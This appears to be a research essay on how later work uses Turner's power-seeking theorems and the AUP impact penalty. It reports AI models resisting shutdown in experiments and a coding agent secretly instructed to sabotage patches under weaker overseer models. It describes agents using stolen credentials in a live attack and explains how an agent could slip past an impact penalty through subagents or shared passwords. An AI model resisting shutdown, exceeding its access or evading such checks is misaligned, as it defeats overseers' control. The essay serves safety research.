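Neither experiment tests the theorems, because developers trained the ten commercial models to follow instructions rather than sampling their reward functions from an orbit. The low rates of resistance therefore don't contradict the theorems, nor does Qwen's 47.5 percent confirm them. The results do count against the inference Turner warned about, from "most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown" directly to "trained agents will usually avoid shutdown". Someone who made that inference would have expected much higher rates.

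The large differences between models support the same conclusion. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) draws on an earlier Palisade Research study, in which resistance to shutdown varied between companies' models, and attributes the behaviour to specific training choices rather than anything inherent in language models. However, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that a follow-up analysis found ambiguous instructions could explain much of that resistance. Biyani and colleagues still found rates from zero to 11.7 percent on Terminal-Bench when they gave every model the same messages. The most likely explanation is differences in training, which the theorems leave out.

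### Did Turner's statements make a difference?

If Turner's objections changed how papers cite the theorems, citations that state the theorems' limits should have become more common after mid-2022, especially among authors who read LessWrong. Some authors should have given his objections as their reason, or started citing the sequel instead of the 2021 paper. Citations of the theorems should also have changed relative to citations of older works on instrumental convergence by Omohundro and Bostrom, which make a similar point informally and whose authors haven't disowned them. This comparison would separate Turner's influence from a general loss of interest in the subject, much as studies of retraction compare retracted papers with matched articles.

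The sample doesn't show this pattern. An unscoped citation from as late as October 2026 listed Omohundro, Bostrom and both theorem papers together. The only scoped citation is imperfect and doesn't mention Turner's change of mind. The sample also has no classified citation by an outside author from before July 2022, so it couldn't show even a dramatic improvement.

Later works rarely mention Turner's statements, but that isn't strong evidence that the statements had no effect. In biomedicine, only about 5 percent of later citations acknowledge even a formal retraction. At that rate, the ten works from after June 2022 would contain about half a mention, and Crawford's remark already exceeds that. Distinguishing a small effect from none would take a much larger sample.

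Any growing caution about the theorems could also plausibly have causes other than Turner's reassessment, since the main objection to counting possible goals is older. Bales and colleagues attribute a version of it to a 2015 paper by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who noted that the goals of future systems won't be arbitrary because they will depend on human intentions, technical limits and training. Bales and colleagues conclude that arguments about power-seeking should pay more attention to the goals AI systems are likely to have. Someone who read their survey could learn to distrust uses of the theorems that don't state their scope, without knowing that Turner had doubts.

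The move from game-playing agents to language models would have had a similar effect. An agent trained from scratch on one reward function at least somewhat resembles the agent in an MDP. A language model trained on human text, then human ratings, then coding tasks has no obvious single reward function to permute. Researchers who work on such models have less reason to consult the theorems, regardless of what Turner says about them.

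Direct experiments have probably done the most to change how researchers cite the theorems. In 2023, Crawford could treat the 2021 paper as the main support for expecting power-seeking because there was little else to examine. In the two experimental papers from 2026, the researchers mention the theorems in part of a sentence and then turn to their own data. This is a better use of the 2021 paper than treating it as a forecast, but nothing in either study suggests that Turner's criticism led to it. Models that could do long tasks had become available, and people wanted to know how they would behave.

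Some people expect power-seeking for reasons that don't depend on the theorems. A commenter on *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?* wrote that power obviously helps people achieve goals, and that a mathematical formalism would do little to raise his confidence. For someone like him, the 2021 paper is a convenient reference for something he already believes, so Turner's objections give him little reason to change his mind or stop citing it. Thorstad, by contrast, thinks researchers turned to formal proofs because the informal arguments had failed to persuade.

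## How later work has used attainable utility preservation

Anyone who builds on AUP must choose auxiliary goals, a version of "doing nothing" to compare actions with, and a weight λ for the penalty. Three works from 2025 and 2026 do this. All three compare actions with a cautious default, but two have dropped AUP's original idea of measuring what the agent could achieve.

### Overseers in place of auxiliary goals

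In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati list three technical problems with AUP. Developers have to calculate the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, they have no principled way to choose λ, and they get no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm.

Overman and Bayati replace the auxiliary values with scores from "overseers", which can be smaller language models. A stronger model proposes several actions, including a cautious default. Each overseer scores every action, and the penalty adds up how far an action's scores differ from the default's. The system then takes the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty. λ increases if the action turns out to be harmful and decreases a little otherwise.

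Suppose a thorough software patch has a usefulness of 0.9 and a penalty of 2, while the default, a minimal patch, has a usefulness of 0.3 and no penalty. With λ at 0.1, the thorough patch scores 0.7 and the system picks it, but it turns out to contain sabotage. The target failure rate is 5 percent and the step size is 0.3, as in the software experiment, so λ rises by 0.3 × 0.95, or 0.285, to 0.385. A similar thorough patch would now score only 0.13, so the system picks the minimal one. Each safe choice lowers λ by 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.015. After six of them, a thorough patch scores 0.31 and the system picks it again over the minimal patch, which still scores 0.3.

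Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run failure rate settles at or below the target, whatever situations the system encounters. The proof assumes that the default action is harmless and that every other action's scores differ at least slightly from the default's. If all the overseers give a harmful action the same scores as the default, no value of λ will stop it.

In the software experiment, the coding agent had secret instructions to sabotage some of its most thorough patches. The overseers were weaker models that saw only part of the code, but they kept the failure rate close to the target. With a 5 percent target, the system solved about half as many problems as it did without oversight, and only slightly more than if it had always used the minimal patch. In a text adventure game with labelled ethical violations, oversight reduced performance much less.

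The new system keeps mainly the form of AUP's penalty, because an overseer's score is an opinion about an action. Penalizing changes in both directions also makes less sense here than in AUP. AUP penalizes gains to discourage power-seeking, but the new system penalizes even a patch that looks less suspicious than the default.

The system also has to observe failures before it becomes more cautious. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, which were the main reason Turner wanted an impact measure for AGI. But it avoids his inner-alignment objection because the penalty applies when the system selects an action, so the strong model doesn't need to have learned it as a goal. Overman and Bayati don't discuss Turner's verdict in the main text, though their system is fairly close to his 2024 suggestion that AUP might help language-model agents check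 with people before drastic actions.

### A low-impact term in a proof about shutdown

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses AUP for something closer to its original purpose. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi scores the agent on five things, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task.

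AUP trades impact against reward, whereas Nayebi weights the low-impact score heavily enough that no gain in task score can outweigh a harmful side effect. For example, if the task score ranges from −1 to 1 and the smallest penalty for a harmful action is 0.1, the low-impact score needs more than 20 times the weight of the task score.

Nayebi calls the low-impact score a "belief-based extension" of AUP. The agent can't see the whole state of the world, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states. The penalty is the average change in the expected values of the auxiliary scores. For example, suppose one auxiliary score is 1 if the power supply works and 0 if it doesn't. An action that lowers the probability the agent assigns to the power supply working from 90 to 60 percent changes that score's expected value by 0.3. If the expected value of the only other auxiliary score stays the same,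 the penalty is 0.15.

These auxiliary scores rate the state itself, not the best the agent could achieve from there. That makes the penalty much easier to calculate, but the penalty detects a lost option only if the designers thought to score it, for example by scoring whether the off-switch still works. In the one-round version, Nayebi also compares the result with a world that stays unchanged, so if a vase was about to fall anyway, its fall counts against the agent. The starting-state version of AUP had a similar flaw and failed the Interference gridworld.

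Nayebi proves that in a one-round game the optimal assistant waits for approval, leaves the off-switch alone, tells the truth and incurs no impact penalty. For longer games, he bounds the probability of failure when the learned scores and the agent's planning are slightly wrong. Any penalty above zero counts as a failure, so designers would need auxiliary scores that don't change during ordinary, approved work. Random scores for every state, as in the gridworlds, wouldn't work, because even crossing a room would change them.

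The main text of Nayebi's paper contains no experiments. He suggests that a language model's internal representations could be used to calculate the penalty with little compute, but he lists long tasks that involve tools as a remaining challenge.

Nayebi cites the 2020 version of the first AUP paper but none of Turner's later criticism. The omission matters more here than in Overman and Bayati's paper, because Nayebi's guarantee assumes an agent that comes close to maximizing the five weighted scores. Turner argues that training on a score may not produce such an agent. Someone could answer this objection by building a planner that explicitly maximizes the scores, but Nayebi also proposes his design for today's language-model assistants, and he would still have to answer the objection for those.

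### Whose options the penalty protects

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) stays closest to the original formula. Its RL agent imagines possible consequences and, as in AUP, compares the value of acting with the value of doing nothing at each step. Unlike AUP, the paper penalizes only decreases in value, because it aims to punish harm to the environment. When Turner and colleagues tried a decreases-only penalty, their agent disabled its off-switch. Penalizing only decreases may suit a helpful robot, but it removes the part of AUP that discouraged agents from gaining power.

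*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which is about training neural networks to care for others, mentions AUP only for comparison. It objects that AUP protects "the agent's own options", and proposes instead to rule out actions that would be unacceptable for the recipient of care and let the agent pursue its objective with the remaining actions. This criticism is reasonable. An agent that preserves its own abilities will often preserve other people's too, since a broken machine is useless to everyone, but the formula doesn't ensure this.

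*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes an agent that tries to increase a measure of how well people can attain a range of possible goals. This measure resembles Turner's POWER applied to humans, though it is closer to research on "empowerment", an older measure of how much an agent can influence its surroundings. Unlike AUP, this approach requires the agent to have a model of how people choose and act.

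### Surveys and safety plans

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reviewed AUP as a proposal still under consideration and suggested further research on the topic, less than a year after Turner called AUP pointless for AGI alignment. They argue that any impact measure needs a default world to compare against, a way to decide which changes matter, and a model that predicts the effects of actions.

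They illustrate the second need with an AI whose actions shift the Earth slightly and so alter the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact were measured by mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. They also discuss a partial solution to the problem of the open front door and the vase. If the agent compares its whole plan with inaction, rather than each step separately, it can open the door, leave and close it again without a penalty for the vase.

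Osogami (2025) is more pessimistic about impact measures in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*. He considers research on them important but thinks they work only in relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, because calculating them requires observing the state of the world. He proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take on its own, since regulators can define and count actions more easily than states. He also notes that little research has studied impact measures in environments that agents can only partly observe, a gap Nayebi tried to fill the same year.

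Broader overviews give the subject less space. The *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists three example topics under safe reinforcement learning: risk-sensitive RL, constrained MDPs and safe exploration. Impact measures could fit under that heading but aren't listed.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), has two lines of defence against misalignment. One is to train a better-aligned model, for example through stronger oversight, and the other is to limit the damage with monitoring and access control. The abstract also mentions "safer design patterns", which could include an impact penalty, but it doesn't name one. Both Turner and Krakovna have worked at DeepMind, so the company's researchers almost certainly know of the idea. But an abstract leaves out a lot, so we can conclude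 only that impact measures aren't among the plan's headline methods.

### Building on a method and citing a theorem

One might expect an author's doubts to matter more for a method than for a theorem, because researchers have to read AUP's formula closely to build on it but can cite *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* just for its title.

Nayebi examined the formula closely, as did Overman and Bayati. They found specific obstacles and changed the mathematics to get around them, but they did not discuss Turner's verdict, "pointless for AGI alignment." One reason may be that this verdict is a judgment about which problems are worth working on, so it doesn't identify a technical problem they could fix, such as auxiliary values that are too hard to calculate.

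Osogami explains what information AUP needs and why that limits its use, but he states no conditions when he writes that "seizing control is often the optimal strategy" for advanced agents. He supports that claim with a single reference, probably to the 2021 power-seeking paper. His own proposal doesn't depend on a particular theorem, so he had little reason to check whether the conditions hold.

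Krakovna and Kramar also used the power-seeking theorems as a method in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They reused the sequel's permutation argument and listed the assumptions they needed. They thanked Turner for feedback, so he had at least one direct chance to influence how others used the theorems. The paper on Hinton's proposal, by contrast, mentions AUP without using it. In these few cases, researchers seem to treat an earlier result more carefully when their own work would fail without it.

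Experiments provide a further check. If Overman and Bayati's penalty had not restrained the coding agent, they would have seen it in their failure rates, whatever Turner thought of AUP. Nayebi's proof can't establish whether a trained system would act on its low-impact score. Although his paper uses a method, Turner's objection about reward applies to it as much as to the 2021 theorems.

### Agents on live systems

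By 2024 Turner found the vase-breaking robot quaint, but in 2026 AI agents took unauthorized actions on live systems, including in the July attack on Hugging Face. None of the works above applies AUP to that attack, so the following is only an analysis of what a penalty on changed options would have required.

The comparison with doing nothing is easy, because the agent can choose not to run the command. The exact penalty would have been impossible to calculate, because for each auxiliary goal someone would have to work out the best an agent could achieve with and without a stolen password, on machines whose contents the operator can't see.

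A rough estimate is more realistic. Before each command runs, other models could judge how much it would extend the agent's access, much as Overman and Bayati's overseers judge patches. They would probably give a high score to using another company's password. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a way to estimate an agent's influence over its environment from text records of its behaviour. That could help operators learn which kinds of action increase an agent's influence, but a penalty has to be calculated before the agent acts.

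A simple rule against using credentials that the operator didn't provide would catch the same command. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions side-effect penalties from RL as background, then describes guards that researchers have built for language-model agents. Some give each tool call only the permissions it needs, and others block actions that are hard to reverse. Neither kind requires auxiliary goals.

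Developers can also penalize specific violations that a program can check for during training. In *RLVP* (2026), training with a penalty but no reward for completing the task reduced success to zero in every run, much as SafeLife agents stood still when the AUP penalty was too strong. The most reliable version combined the penalty with a task reward, credit for complying and demonstrations of compliant behaviour.

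AUP would therefore be worth the extra trouble mainly for harmful actions that nobody had thought to list. It is harder to use for this purpose with highly capable agents. As Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions in great detail also foresees more change from ordinary actions, so a crude penalty is more likely to stop it from acting at all.

The attack also involved many agents working together. Naiff and Goel review Armstrong's argument about subagents and conclude that an agent can get around a penalty on gaining abilities, though not one on losing them, by creating a second agent. Sharing information could have a similar effect. An agent that passes a password to another may become no better at achieving its own auxiliary goals, so its penalty could be close to zero even though the other agent gains access to a server. To catch this, the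 operator would have to know which agents were working together and calculate the penalty for the group.
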